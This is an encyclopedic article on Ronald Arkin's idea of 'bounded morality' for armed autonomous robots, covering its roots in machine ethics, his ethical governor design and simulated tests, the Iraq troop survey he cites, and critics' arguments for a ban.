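# Ronald Arkin's concept of bounded morality for robots in narrow domains

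## What bounded morality means and where the phrase came from

Bounded morality is a term from machine ethics, the effort to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. A machine with bounded morality follows moral standards only in the situations its designers built it for. The term is best known from the work of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who applies it to armed robots. Arkin directed the university's Mobile Robot Laboratory and based much of his robotics on the study of animal behaviour. *Ronald C. Arkin*, a profile on the law and policy site Just Security, lists research funding from the US Army, the Navy and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. It also describes a project to create an "artificial conscience" for military robots under a Defense Department contract from 2006. Arkin's 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous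 Robots*, draws largely on that work.

Arkin claims that an armed robot can be fit for some kinds of combat without being a moral agent. A moral agent, such as an ordinary adult, can judge right and wrong for itself and be held responsible for what it does. Arkin would give the robot a narrow mission and two sets of explicit rules in place of moral judgment.

The first set is the laws of war, the international rules on conduct in armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, group them under four principles:

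- Military necessity: any use of force must bring a military advantage.
- Humanity: armies may not use inhumane weapons or mistreat civilians.
- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants from civilians and from fighters who have surrendered or are wounded.
- Proportionality: an attack must not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage expected.

The other set is the rules of engagement, a military authority's orders on when and how its forces may use force. These must comply with the laws of war, so they can only narrow what a soldier may legally do. For example, the law may permit an attack on an enemy convoy, but the orders for a mission may limit attacks to marked zones.

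In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin's test of success is whether robots can follow the laws of war better than human soldiers without performing the mission less well. He thought they ultimately could, "but not soon and not easily", and he expected that no robot would ever be perfectly ethical.

### From bounded rationality to bounded morality

The phrase echoes "bounded rationality", a theory of the American social scientist Herbert Simon. Simon argued that people can consider only a few options and tend to take the first one that satisfies them, as Wallach (2007) explained in a lecture on machine morality. A chess player who looks a few moves ahead and plays a decent move is rational in this sense. Economists had often pictured a rational person as surveying every option and picking the best.

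Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, applied the idea to morals in a 2004 workshop paper, "Artificial Morality: Bounded Rationality, Bounded Morality and Emotions". *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) credits Simon and applies the phrase to human beings, who use rules of thumb and gut feelings to avoid endless calculation. The bound here is a limit of the mind. Wallach expected computers to be less bounded than people, in theory, because they could handle more information and examine more courses of action, but he added that people remain better at framing a problem, recognising patterns and working with incomplete information.

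Arkin took up a different meaning, which comes from *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006). Colin Allen, a philosopher, and Iva Smit, a consultant, wrote the article with Wallach for a magazine read by AI researchers. They imagined how an engineer might build a moral machine by treating ethics as one more set of constraints on a program, like a limit on memory or speed. The constraints could be specific ("Obey posted speed limits") or abstract ("Never cause harm to a human being"). They could be hard, so that the machine never breaks them, or soft, so that it may stretch them for another goal. The engineer would then have to find the right constraints and the right formulas for settling conflicts between them.

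Allen and his co-authors called the result "a kind of 'bounded morality'". Such a machine behaves inoffensively as long as every situation it meets fits the general constraints its designers predicted. That condition can fail in the article's running example, a driverless train. A train with a rule to brake for people on the track will behave well for years. But if one day it cannot stop, and there are five workers on one branch and a child on the other, the braking rule does not determine where it should steer.

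Allen and colleagues presented this approach as what engineers and computer scientists might do, without recommending it over others. They then asked where the constraints might come from. Philosophers would probably want to encode an ethical theory, but such theories often recommend incompatible actions or none at all, and the consequences of any action continue indefinitely, so no computer could finish adding them up. Psychologists might prefer to develop a machine through stages, as children develop, though this method is unreliable even with children. Allen and colleagues also observed that the hundreds of engineers who contribute to a complex machine commonly find that they cannot predict what it will do in a new situation. This bears directly on bounded morality, because a morality that depends on its designers' foresight is limited by that foresight.

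### A code that already exists

Arkin was using the phrase by 2007, in a long technical report he wrote with Army funding. The security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted the report's conclusion on his blog the following January, in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008). The conclusion lists reasoning for bounded morality among the problems still to be solved.

Arkin, however, could say where the constraints should come from, which the designer of a household robot cannot, because nobody has written down an agreed code for helping strangers or keeping secrets. States have been writing a code for war since the first Geneva Convention of 1864. Arkin and colleagues count 196 states as parties to the Geneva Conventions of 1949, and 174, 169 and 79 as parties to the three later protocols. The treaties draw on just war theory, a Western tradition of thought about when and how to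 fight that goes back some 1,600 years to St Augustine. In a chapter for the UN disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), Arkin conceded that philosophers dispute which ethical framework a machine should follow, but argued that just war theory is the agreed basis for conduct on the battlefield. An engineer can therefore take the rules as given and encode them.

This removes one of the difficulties that Allen and his co-authors raised, but not others. In the same chapter, Arkin explains that codes of ethics are hard to program because their principles are abstract and conflict in particular cases, their conditions are open to interpretation, and the actions they call for are vague. The laws of war share at least some of these traits. Proportionality forbids "excessive" civilian harm, for example, but no treaty gives a number. But in an interview with the Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation,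 Arkin said that the law clearly marks what is acceptable and that "the hard part is seeing through the fog of war". A robot programmed with the rule against shooting the wounded may still fail to recognise that a man is wounded.

Agreement on the law also covers less than agreement on morals would. A pacifist can hold that all war is wrong, whatever the treaties permit. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge this in a recent paper, which cites sources up to 2024, and name four concerns that legal compliance does not settle. The first is honour. The second is the effect of an attack on the population after the war, since lawful killing can produce a new generation of enemies. The third is the "soldier's dilemma", in which every option is bad, such as how to respond to an armed child whom the law would let a soldier shoot. The fourth is a duty to try actively to reduce civilian deaths, even at some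 sacrifice, where the law might merely tolerate them. They treat legal compliance as the baseline and score these concerns separately, as an optional addition. The "moral standards" in bounded morality are therefore primarily legal ones, and Arkin now says openly that they do not cover all the ethics of a battle.

### Why the robot need not be a moral agent

Arkin sets full moral agency aside because his goal is a robot that violates a written code less often than soldiers do. A machine meant to have good judgement about everything might well need the whole range of human moral faculties. Among the causes of war crimes, Arkin lists revenge after heavy losses, contempt for a dehumanised enemy, unclear orders, inexperience, frustration, and pleasure in the power to kill. A robot built without anger or fear, and with no need to protect itself, could avoid several of these. On this reasoning,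 it could follow the code better than soldiers do without being a moral agent or understanding why killing civilians is wrong. The argument assumes that the robot can perceive its surroundings well enough to apply the code, and Arkin counts identifying targets and recognising people who are out of the fight among the "profound technological challenges" ahead.

Allen and his co-authors had taken a similar approach on more general grounds. Philosophers and lawyers often reserve moral agency for sentient beings with free will, and the three authors disagreed about whether a computer could ever have a mind. They proposed to put that question off and work on machines that act *as if* they were moral agents. Arkin adds that because the robot has no moral agency, a human must always bear responsibility for what it does, as with any other weapon. That person could be a soldier, commander, policymaker,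 industrialist or scientist. People have long disputed whether this is enough.

The word "autonomous" causes confusion because philosophers and roboticists use it differently. Philosophers use it for a being with free will and moral agency. Roboticists, as Arkin explains in UNODA, mean only that people have delegated decisions to a machine they programmed beforehand. An autonomous weapon in this sense selects and attacks targets without further human action once a commander has given it a mission. The Phalanx, a gun system that defends warships, can already search for, track and fire on incoming threats by itself, and nobody takes it for a moral agent. Arkin compares the robot's freedom to a soldier's, since both receive a mission from a commander and must carry it out within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The comparison does not extend to responsibility, which a soldier can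 bear and, on Arkin's own account, the robot cannot.

### Two definitions of the bound

Arkin has explained "bounded morality" in two ways that sound alike but describe different things. In the 2013 essay, he glosses it in square brackets as "narrow, highly situation-specific conditions", which describes the circumstances in which people use the robot. In *Counterpoint*, his 2015 contribution to a published debate on banning lethal autonomous weapons, a footnote defines it as adhering to moral standards within the situations a system was designed for, which describes how the robot behaves. The footnote cites the 2006 article by Allen, Wallach and Smit.

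The two definitions differ in how they treat a robot that guards a strip of land closed to civilians. On the earlier definition, the bound is the closed strip, and military planners are responsible for keeping the situation narrow. If a family wanders in and the robot fires on them, the obvious complaint is against whoever judged that the strip would stay empty. On the later definition, the bound concerns the robot's conduct across a set of situations, and its engineers must provide some evidence that it behaves properly in all of them. If they designed it to cope with stray civilians, the shooting is a failure of the machine. Otherwise, the family's arrival has put the robot outside the bounds of its morality, even though it has stayed in place.

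The later definition is more demanding, and it gives testers a standard to test against. It also makes one of Arkin's recommendations harder to apply. He would restrict autonomous weapons to specialised missions "where bounded morality applies", such as guarding a perimeter. Under the 2013 wording, those are missions in narrow conditions, which a planner can at least try to identify, but under the 2015 wording the recommendation nearly amounts to using the robot where it behaves well. The advice is useful only if someone can specify those situations in advance and recognise when a real situation no longer fits them. Neither definition covers what the robot should do when that happens.

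### Where the idea sits among kinds of machine morality

Wallach and Allen distinguish two levels of morality in machines, both short of genuine moral agency. With *operational morality*, the designers foresee all the options the system will face and program the right response to each, as with a lift door that reopens when it touches a passenger's arm. *Functional morality* applies when designers cannot foresee everything and the machine must assess a situation for itself. A household robot would need it to decide whether to abandon an errand and help a stranger who has fallen in the street. The definition in their 2009 book *Moral Machines* covers agents that "monitor and regulate their behavior" in light of the harms they may cause or the duties they may neglect, and it does not require consciousness. The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes this definition with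 approval.

The philosopher James Moor offered another classification in 2006, in "The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics". His lowest category is any machine whose use has ethical consequences, even an alarm clock that gets a surgeon to work on time. Next are *implicit ethical agents*, such as a cash machine built to pay out the correct sum. An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical considerations and reasons from them. A hospital program might do this by weighing a patient's wishes against the patient's welfare and advising a doctor whether to accept a refusal of treatment. A *full ethical agent* can also justify its judgements, and has the consciousness, intentions and free will that we ordinarily credit to people. An example is a nurse who lets a family stay past visiting hours and can explain why.

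Arkin's robot would be an explicit ethical agent in Moor's scheme, though only for decisions about force, because a software module that Arkin calls the ethical governor would check each proposed attack against encoded rules. In Wallach and Allen's terms, the robot falls between operational and functional morality. It evaluates its own actions, as in functional morality, but its good conduct depends on its designers having foreseen the kind of situation it is in, as in operational morality. Wallach wrote that many gradations lie between these levels, and that part of the challenge would be to restrict machines to contexts in which people could rely on them.

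Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, come closest to Arkin's position. They argue that a machine working in a constrained domain faces only bounded moral demands, and so may not need emotions, empathy, consciousness or an understanding of other minds, but that machines which interact with people in social settings will need a range of these capacities. Arkin's missions are narrow in place and purpose, but they involve many people, and a soldier who raises his hands is trying to communicate. A robot that has to recognise a surrender may need some of those capacities even in a small, clearly marked area.

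## Arkin's design for rules inside the robot, 2007 to 2009

Arkin lists four "daunting problems" in the conclusion of his 2007 report for the US Army, which Schneier reprinted. The first, reasoning for bounded morality, means turning treaties and battlefield ethics into a form that a machine can use in real time. The others are to keep a robot's behaviour within fixed ethical limits, to adjust the robot if it breaks a norm anyway, and to make clear who is responsible for deploying it. Arkin proposed a software component for each problem, and his 2009 book describes the whole design.

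Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes a small project, with support for a tenth of his time, half the time of three graduate students and part of an undergraduate's. Besides designing the software, the team ran an online survey of roboticists, policymakers, people with military experience and the general public. Of the respondents, 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, and 66% wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. The more concrete a standard was, the more likely respondents were to apply it to both soldiers and robots, with the laws of war first and "additional moral standards" last. Respondents accepted robots most readily for reconnaissance and least readily for crowd control. These answers fit a design with written rules and narrow missions, but they come from a narrow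 group. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, and only 11% of respondents were women.

### The bound in the mathematics

Arkin took his notation from behaviour-based robotics, which builds a robot's conduct out of many simple behaviours. The set *S* contains the situations the robot may meet, and the set *R* contains the responses it can make. A behaviour is a mapping from *S* to *R* that assigns a response to each situation. For example, a behaviour for avoiding obstacles might assign "turn left" to "wall on the right".

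Some behaviours can produce a lethal response, such as firing a weapon. Arkin adds a set *C* of constraints that encode the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A lethal behaviour counts as ethical if its responses satisfy every constraint in *C*. The design is supposed to keep the robot within this ethical subset of lethal behaviours.

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, state the same requirement for individual responses. The robot may not carry out any response in the set of unethical lethal responses. If its controller proposes one, the software must replace it with an acceptable alternative or with the "null response", which means the robot does not carry out the attack.

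Arkin's formal goals, as Briggs (2010) presents them in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of slides for a course at Tufts University, define ethical behaviour only for the situations that the robot can discern. In the mathematics, this limit is the bound in bounded morality. A robot cannot respond differently to two situations that its sensors and software do not tell apart. If it cannot distinguish a soldier who raises a rifle from a farmer who raises a hoe, *C* can attach only one verdict to both.

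The formal guarantee holds only for distinctions that the robot can make. This bound differs from both definitions that Arkin later gave in words, because it depends neither on where planners confine the robot, such as an empty strip of land, nor on what engineers intend it to cope with, such as stray civilians.

### The decision to fire

The ethical governor applies the constraints while the robot operates. Arkin named it after James Watt's governor, a device that kept a steam engine running within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the controller, which proposes actions, and the machinery that carries them out, so every proposal to use lethal force must pass through it.

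Each constraint is a short database record with a plain-language description, the law or order behind the rule, a marker for whether the rule is active on the current mission, and a logical condition that the software can evaluate. One prohibition, for example, protects cultural property such as religious buildings and museums. If the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark, the governor blocks the attack.

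Prohibitions can come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, but obligations to fire come only from the rules of engagement. In his chapter for UNODA, Arkin traces these obligations to a human commander. The software stores the laws of war in long-term memory, which nobody can change without special "two-key" permission, and the orders for a particular mission in short-term memory.

Before the governor will consider any attack, someone must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there must be a military need. The governor then works through four checks:

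1. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty. Its perception software assigns the target to a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and attaches a measure of certainty, which must reach a threshold that planners set before the mission.
2. The attack must not violate any active prohibition.
3. At least one active obligation must require force in this situation.
4. The robot must find a way of attacking that meets the test of proportionality.

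If any check fails, the robot holds fire. When a prohibition blocks the attack, the governor also reports the rule to the robot's planning software and the human operator. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies that person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take them prisoner. If the robot can't clearly identify what it has detected, it can try to get a better look.

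The robot holds fire by default, which partly settles what it should do in a situation that nobody designed it for. If no order covers the situation, the third check fails and the robot does not shoot. But the default does not help when an order applies and the designers have left out a prohibition. An order to attack enemy convoys would also apply to a convoy carrying prisoners of war, unless someone had written a rule for that case.

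The governor also cannot catch mistaken identity, because it has no independent information about the scene. In the earlier example of a family who wander into a closed strip of land, the robot holds fire if it identifies them as civilians or is unsure. But if it identifies them as enemy soldiers with high certainty, and its orders are to engage intruders, the governor treats them as legitimate targets.

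### From treaty language to code

In 2007 Arkin expected the reasoning to need modal logics, a family of formal systems that includes deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The prototype instead used a much simpler logic, in which conditions are true-or-false statements joined by words such as "and". Arkin and colleagues justified this by arguing that the laws of war and the rules of engagement set out relatively clearly which actions they require or forbid. They thought deontic logic would suit health care or more intimate dealings between people and robots, which would require deeper reasoning.

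The simplification makes real-time reasoning easier, but it means the robot does not interpret the law. People must do that beforehand, when they write the conditions, and the results can differ from the legal text. For example, the description attached to the cultural property constraint forbids attacks on certain buildings. The coded condition is more cautious and forbids attacks on any target near such a building, even if the weapon would leave the building untouched. A different programmer could have encoded the same description more loosely, and the governor would have applied that version just as strictly.

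Proportionality required more interpretation. The treaties give no number for "excessive" civilian harm, so Arkin's team created a scale. Each target in the prototype had a score for military necessity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and a table set the most collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property) that the robot was allowed to cause at each score.

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage permitted |
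|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The team chose these values purely for illustration. At the highest score, the table rules nothing out, so only the prohibitions limit the attack.

Once the limit is set, the program searches for a way to attack. It starts with the most effective weapon and discards every option that would violate a prohibition. From the remaining options, it picks the one with the least estimated harm. If that harm exceeds the limit, the program repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot does not fire.

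Arkin based this search on the principle of double intention, which he took from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. The older doctrine of double effect excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, as long as they are not disproportionate. Walzer's principle also requires attackers to try to reduce those deaths. The prototype's search only partly meets this requirement, because it stops at the first weapon under the limit without checking whether a weaker one would harm fewer people.

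### The other components

The governor is the last check on a proposed attack, and Arkin intended it to work alongside three other components. One of these, *ethical behavioural control*, would build the constraints into each behaviour, so that the controller would seldom propose an unlawful attack for the governor to block.

The *ethical adaptor* allows for the possibility that the rules will sometimes fail. When something has gone wrong, it changes the robot's later behaviour in response to the consequences of its actions, using a simple model of moral emotions such as guilt. Arkin wanted robots without anger or fear, but he thought that something with the function of guilt could make them more restrained.

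*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype of the *responsibility advisor*, which advises the people in charge before a mission begins. The constraints include plain-language descriptions partly for the advisor's use, since an operator who takes responsibility for a robot needs to know which rules the robot will follow. The governor permits no attack until someone has accepted responsibility.

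### A convoy near a hospital

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft ordered to search for enemy forces and attack them inside two marked zones. In one scenario, the aircraft identifies a small enemy convoy in the second zone. A hospital is close by to the west, a crowded apartment building is to the north, and a parked taxi is to the south. The controller proposes an attack, and the governor begins its checks.

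The governor checks the prohibitions first. One forbids attacks outside the marked zones, but the convoy is inside them. Others protect hospitals and cultural property, which the convoy is not. Since no prohibition rules out the convoy as a target, the governor then checks the obligations and finds an order that applies: "Enemy convoys must be engaged."

That leaves the question of how to attack. The targets in this area have a necessity score of 2, so the robot may accept only a low level of collateral damage. The three neighbours of the convoy affect the search in different ways:

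- The hospital is under a prohibition, so the program discards every option that would damage it.
- No prohibition covers the apartment building, but damage to it would exceed the limit for a target of this importance. The program discards those options too.
- The taxi is the hard case, because no remaining option removes all risk to civilians. The limit allows a small amount of harm, and the governor permits an attack that may kill the people in the taxi.

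The hospital would stay protected however important the target was. The apartment building might not, because a higher score for military necessity would raise the limit on collateral damage, and at a score of 5 the table would permit even high collateral damage. The order to engage convoys and the military necessity score, both decided by humans before the flight, therefore strongly affect what happens to the people nearby. The choice of weapon also matters. The aircraft carried a less powerful weapon too, but once the stronger one had passed, the published procedure did not have the program check whether the weaker one would have spared the taxi.

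In another scenario, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. It has identified them and they are inside a marked zone, but the governor blocks the attack because the team classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. A lawyer might question whether a rule about cultural property protects soldiers standing on it, but the programmers had already decided that it does.

### What the simulation tested

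The team ran both scenarios in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions, without physical aircraft, and presented them as a test of feasibility. They set the controller to attack every enemy it identified so that the governor would have attacks to block. This controller was cruder than anything Arkin proposed to put into service. The tests showed that software could apply coded rules to a proposed attack, block it when a prohibition applied, and choose among the lawful alternatives when none did. Neither scenario compared the system with human soldiers, a comparison that Arkin's own test of success would require.

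The simulation also used hypothetical figures for the weapons' effects. It assumed that the aircraft had correctly identified the convoy as an enemy force and had the information it needed about the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi. Arkin and colleagues state that their research assumes accurate identification, with a sound measure of its uncertainty. In 2012 they conceded that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they expected machines to surpass people at it eventually. The prototype therefore did not test what Arkin himself considers the hard part of his proposal, seeing through the fog of war.

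### A second written code: Parkinson's care

The governor's basic structure requires a setting narrow enough for designers to describe and rules they can encode, but it does not require a weapon. Other researchers have found such settings and rules outside combat. In the chapter for UNODA, Arkin cites British work on unmanned civil aircraft, where the rules come from airmanship and cover problems such as low fuel or an intruder in shared airspace.

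In 2017 Shim, Arkin and others published a version of the governor for people with early-stage Parkinson's disease and their carers. The disease can stiffen a patient's face, so a carer may misread what the patient feels. A small humanoid robot intervenes, much as an occupational therapist would, when the relationship between patient and carer starts to go beyond acceptable bounds. Its rules come from occupational therapy manuals.

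On the battlefield, the governor checks what the robot is about to do, and its main power is to stop an action. But in the care setting, the rules apply to how two people treat each other, and a breach prompts the robot to act. A therapy manual lacks the legal force of the Geneva Conventions, but a mistaken intervention is far less likely to kill someone.

The rules still depend on what the robot can perceive. For example, a rule about a carer who is losing patience would be useful only if the robot could recognise impatience in the carer's speech.

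## The case for narrow missions and the doubts about it, from 2010

The simulations gave no reason to think that a robot would treat civilians better than a soldier would. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argued for that claim in 2010, and he returned to it in essays of 2013 and 2015. His argument runs as follows:

1. Soldiers often break the laws of war, and neither legislation nor training has stopped them.
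2. A robot does not have to protect itself, and engineers can build it without anger or fear.
3. In a narrow mission, the rules are few enough for engineers to encode.
4. Robots could therefore come to harm fewer noncombatants than soldiers do in such missions.

The second premise matters most when it is unclear who someone is. A soldier at a checkpoint may have seconds to decide whether the driver of a speeding car is a bomber or lost, and waiting could get the soldier killed. A robot can wait, and its commander can send it closer to find out. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than people, including radar that sees through walls, and to combine information from many sources faster. They could report crimes by either side and avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites this as a likely factor in the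 USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Arkin argued in 2013 that if robots did save lives in this way, there might even be a duty to use them. He pointed out that the campaign group Human Rights Watch had taken this view of precision-guided weapons in cities, and he thought its call for a ban on autonomous weapons contradicted that position.

Arkin's argument starts from crimes but draws a conclusion about harm, which is a wider category. Many civilians die in lawful attacks or through honest mistakes, and a robot's lack of anger would not prevent those deaths. For them, his case depends on the robot's patience and sensors.

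### The Army's survey of troops in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence for the first premise is *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), a study by the US Army's Office of the Surgeon General. The team worked in Iraq from 28 August to 3 October 2006, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). It questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and held focus groups, according to Harben's report for the Army, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007). Earlier teams had studied mental health in the same war, but this was the first to ask about ethics.

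About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants, which meant damaging property, or hitting or kicking someone, when it was not necessary. Those with high levels of anger or combat were nearly twice as likely to report it as those with low levels. In the figures that Arkin quotes, 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. On other questions, he gives separate figures for soldiers and Marines:

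| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

The published figures differ. Arkin's numbers imply that 55% of soldiers would report a comrade for harming an innocent person, but Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, put it at 44% for the same survey. They also report that 13% of soldiers admitted to property damage alone. Either set of figures supports Arkin's general point that misconduct was common, but the exact percentages should be treated with caution.

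Self-reports have other weaknesses. Troops may hide misconduct for fear of punishment, even in an anonymous survey, and they decide for themselves whether kicking in a door was "necessary". The Associated Press reported at the time that officials chose the units with the most combat, so the sample was not typical of the whole force. The survey is good evidence that many troops in heavy combat admitted to abuse and would tolerate it in others, but it does not show how often troops killed civilians unlawfully, because the 10% figure covers only property damage and blows.

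Arkin thought it unrealistic to expect ordinary people to keep to the laws of war amid the horror of battle, "even when trained". Warner and colleagues later found some evidence that training might help. Between December 2007 and January 2008, officers in one brigade in Iraq led their troops in 60-to-90-minute discussions of film clips about ethical dilemmas. In surveys of the brigade, the share of soldiers who admitted to needless property damage fell from 13.6% before the training to 5.0% three to four months afterwards. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36% to 59%.

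The trial had no control group, and some soldiers may have learned which answers their officers wanted. But anyone who accepts self-reports as evidence of misconduct should give some weight to self-reports of improvement. A robot that outperformed the soldiers of 2006 might not outperform better-trained soldiers.

The survey also provides little evidence of how soldiers behave in the missions Arkin would give to robots. The troops surveyed were fighting insurgents who lived among civilians, and he does not want autonomous weapons used in that kind of war.

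### The missions Arkin would allow

In 2015 Arkin gave three examples of missions where bounded morality applies: clearing rooms, countersniper operations (finding and stopping a hidden gunman), and guarding a perimeter in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. He would use robotic weapons in intense wars between states, where he thinks they are less likely to encounter civilians than in counterinsurgencies. He thinks they should work alongside soldiers, not replace them, and that people should be able to override them during a mission.

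The three missions are narrow in different respects. Room clearing is confined to a small space, but the people inside may include hostages, children and fighters trying to surrender, so the robot would need to be good at distinguishing them from legitimate targets. In countersniper work, the gunman's shot helps to identify him, but he may be firing from an occupied building. The Korean demilitarized zone is the easiest case because few civilians are there, though a person crossing it could be a defector.

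Arkin also wants a moratorium that would last until researchers have shown a benefit to civilians. In 2013 he backed a call for one by Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. His 2015 version covered both development and deployment but allowed research to continue, though it may be hard to separate research from development. Arkin (2020), in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, kept the moratorium and added that if the technology cannot reduce harm to civilians, "then indeed it should be banned". He therefore disagrees with supporters of a ban partly about timing, because they would prohibit the weapons now, while he would first find out whether the weapons can save lives.

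### Does doubting the goal mean doubting AI?

Arkin ended his 2015 essay by challenging other AI researchers. If they collectively believed that machines could never exceed human conduct even in narrow battlefield situations, he would take them to be asserting that "artificial intelligence in general is unattainable". A machine with all of a person's abilities could guard a perimeter at least as lawfully as a person does, so someone who thinks no machine will ever do so cannot consistently expect machines to match people at everything.

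This counts against the claim that the goal can never be reached, but most practical objections do not depend on that claim. A researcher can expect human-level AI and still think that current systems confuse surrender with attack, that nobody can test a weapon well enough to trust it, or that armies will not keep it to narrow missions. Others would object even to a machine with perfect judgement. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, for example, argues that killing by machine fails to respect the person killed.

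The challenge also raises a problem for bounded morality. Narrow missions were attractive because a robot could do them without the full range of human abilities. If clearing a room lawfully required human-level intelligence, Arkin's goal might still be achievable, but keeping the mission narrow would not have made it much easier.

### Telling civilians from fighters

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, has argued for years that machines cannot make the distinction between civilians and combatants, though sensors may let them tell a person from a vehicle. The law is of limited help to a programmer, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians only as people who do not belong to the armed forces. Many fighters in modern wars wear no uniform, so a robot would have to judge them by what they are doing.

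Human Rights Watch made a similar argument in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. In one example, a mother runs after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise her fear and their game, but a robot might detect only two armed people and a third person running towards it. Human Rights Watch (2016) repeated its call for a ban, which would cover weapons that select and attack targets without "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The ban would rule out Arkin's arrangement, in which a commander authorises a mission and the robot decides on the attacks within it.

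Arkin replies that declaring something impossible does not make it so, and he cites supersonic aircraft and self-driving cars as engineering achievements. He sees no fundamental scientific barrier, though he acknowledges that the problem is unsolved. His better reply is that a robot that can risk being shot at could hold its fire until someone attacks, and then it would not need to understand the mother's expression. A robot has less to perceive on missions that let it wait longer. But Arkin also wants robots to perform their missions as well as soldiers do, and an enemy who knew that they waited could exploit the delay.

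By late 2026, activists were saying that armed drones had independently struck targets in a few cases, though not on a wide scale, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reported growing alarm about the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Neither report gives an error rate. Applying Arkin's test would require knowing how often the weapon mistakes civilians for targets, and how often soldiers make the same mistake in similar conditions. A high hit rate would not be enough, because a drone can accurately hit a farmer's truck that its software has mistaken for a military one.

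Wallach (2017), in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, doubted that anyone could collect convincing benchmarks from combat the way engineers can for car accidents. He allowed that realistic simulations might show robots outperforming people.

### When a mission stops being narrow

Wallach, who helped introduce the phrase "bounded morality", later supported a ban. One of his examples shows how a narrow mission can change while it is under way. An army loads a four-legged robot with explosives, programs it to blow up at a military outpost, and sends it there. During the journey, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital for injured civilians. The robot has a specific route and target, but it still attacks a hospital. Wallach proposes having a person inspect the site at the last minute.

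Using the robots in wars between states, as Arkin prefers, would make such cases rarer but would not eliminate them, because those wars also reach cities, as in Ukraine. His human override could save the hospital if someone sees the change in time. But Arkin himself argues that battle is becoming too fast for soldiers to make sound decisions, and that speed would also limit the person supervising the robot.

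Armies may also deliberately use a weapon outside its intended mission, for example by moving a robot built to guard an empty strip of land to a checkpoint. In a 2013 essay, Arkin listed this "mission creep" among the objections, along with the spread of the weapons to other users, and referred readers to his earlier writings for his answers. He argued in the essay that existing law forbids weapons that cannot distinguish civilians, and that the people responsible should answer for violations. He thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and noted that Pope Innocent II had banned the crossbow in 1139.

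Wallach accepts that a ban would be hard to enforce. People can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and the difference between a lethal and a non-lethal robot may be a few lines of code. Inspectors could miss that code, or an army could add it after they left. Arkin's limits face the same problem, since an inspector could not easily tell whether a robot's software restricts it to the Korean zone. Wallach still thinks a ban is worth having because it would single out users for condemnation and slow an arms race. He also fears that weapons that spare a country's own troops will make it more willing to start wars. In that case, robots could cause fewer civilian deaths per mission but more in total.

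Even if everyone respects the intended mission, the robot has to detect when its surroundings no longer fit that mission. Holding fire by default does not help if the robot misidentifies a target with high certainty. For example, software that has learned to recognise outposts by their tents and trucks may classify a field hospital as an outpost. Wallach stresses that complex systems sometimes behave in ways their designers did not expect, and that no test can cover every situation. Each update can require more testing, and he thinks it impossible to keep retesting a weapon that continues to learn in the field. Arkin's answer is to introduce the weapons gradually, after research has resolved the open questions. This would limit the damage from early failures, but the robot would still need to detect unfamiliar scenes.

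Even within the intended mission, a governor with correct rules can still make errors when its facts are wrong, since it has no way to catch mistaken identity. Arkin expects better sensors and more sources of information, which should reduce such errors as long as the sources are independent and don't, for example, all rely on the same outdated map.

### Wallach's alternative to a list of missions

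Wallach would begin with a general prohibition and add exceptions. He proposes that only moral agents should make life-and-death decisions about human beings, so a person would have to approve each lethal attack in real time. He accepts exceptions for defences against unmanned missiles, and would consider others, such as protecting refugees or fighting in an area with no noncombatants. Whoever wanted an exception would have to show that the weapon was controllable and that someone would be responsible for its use.

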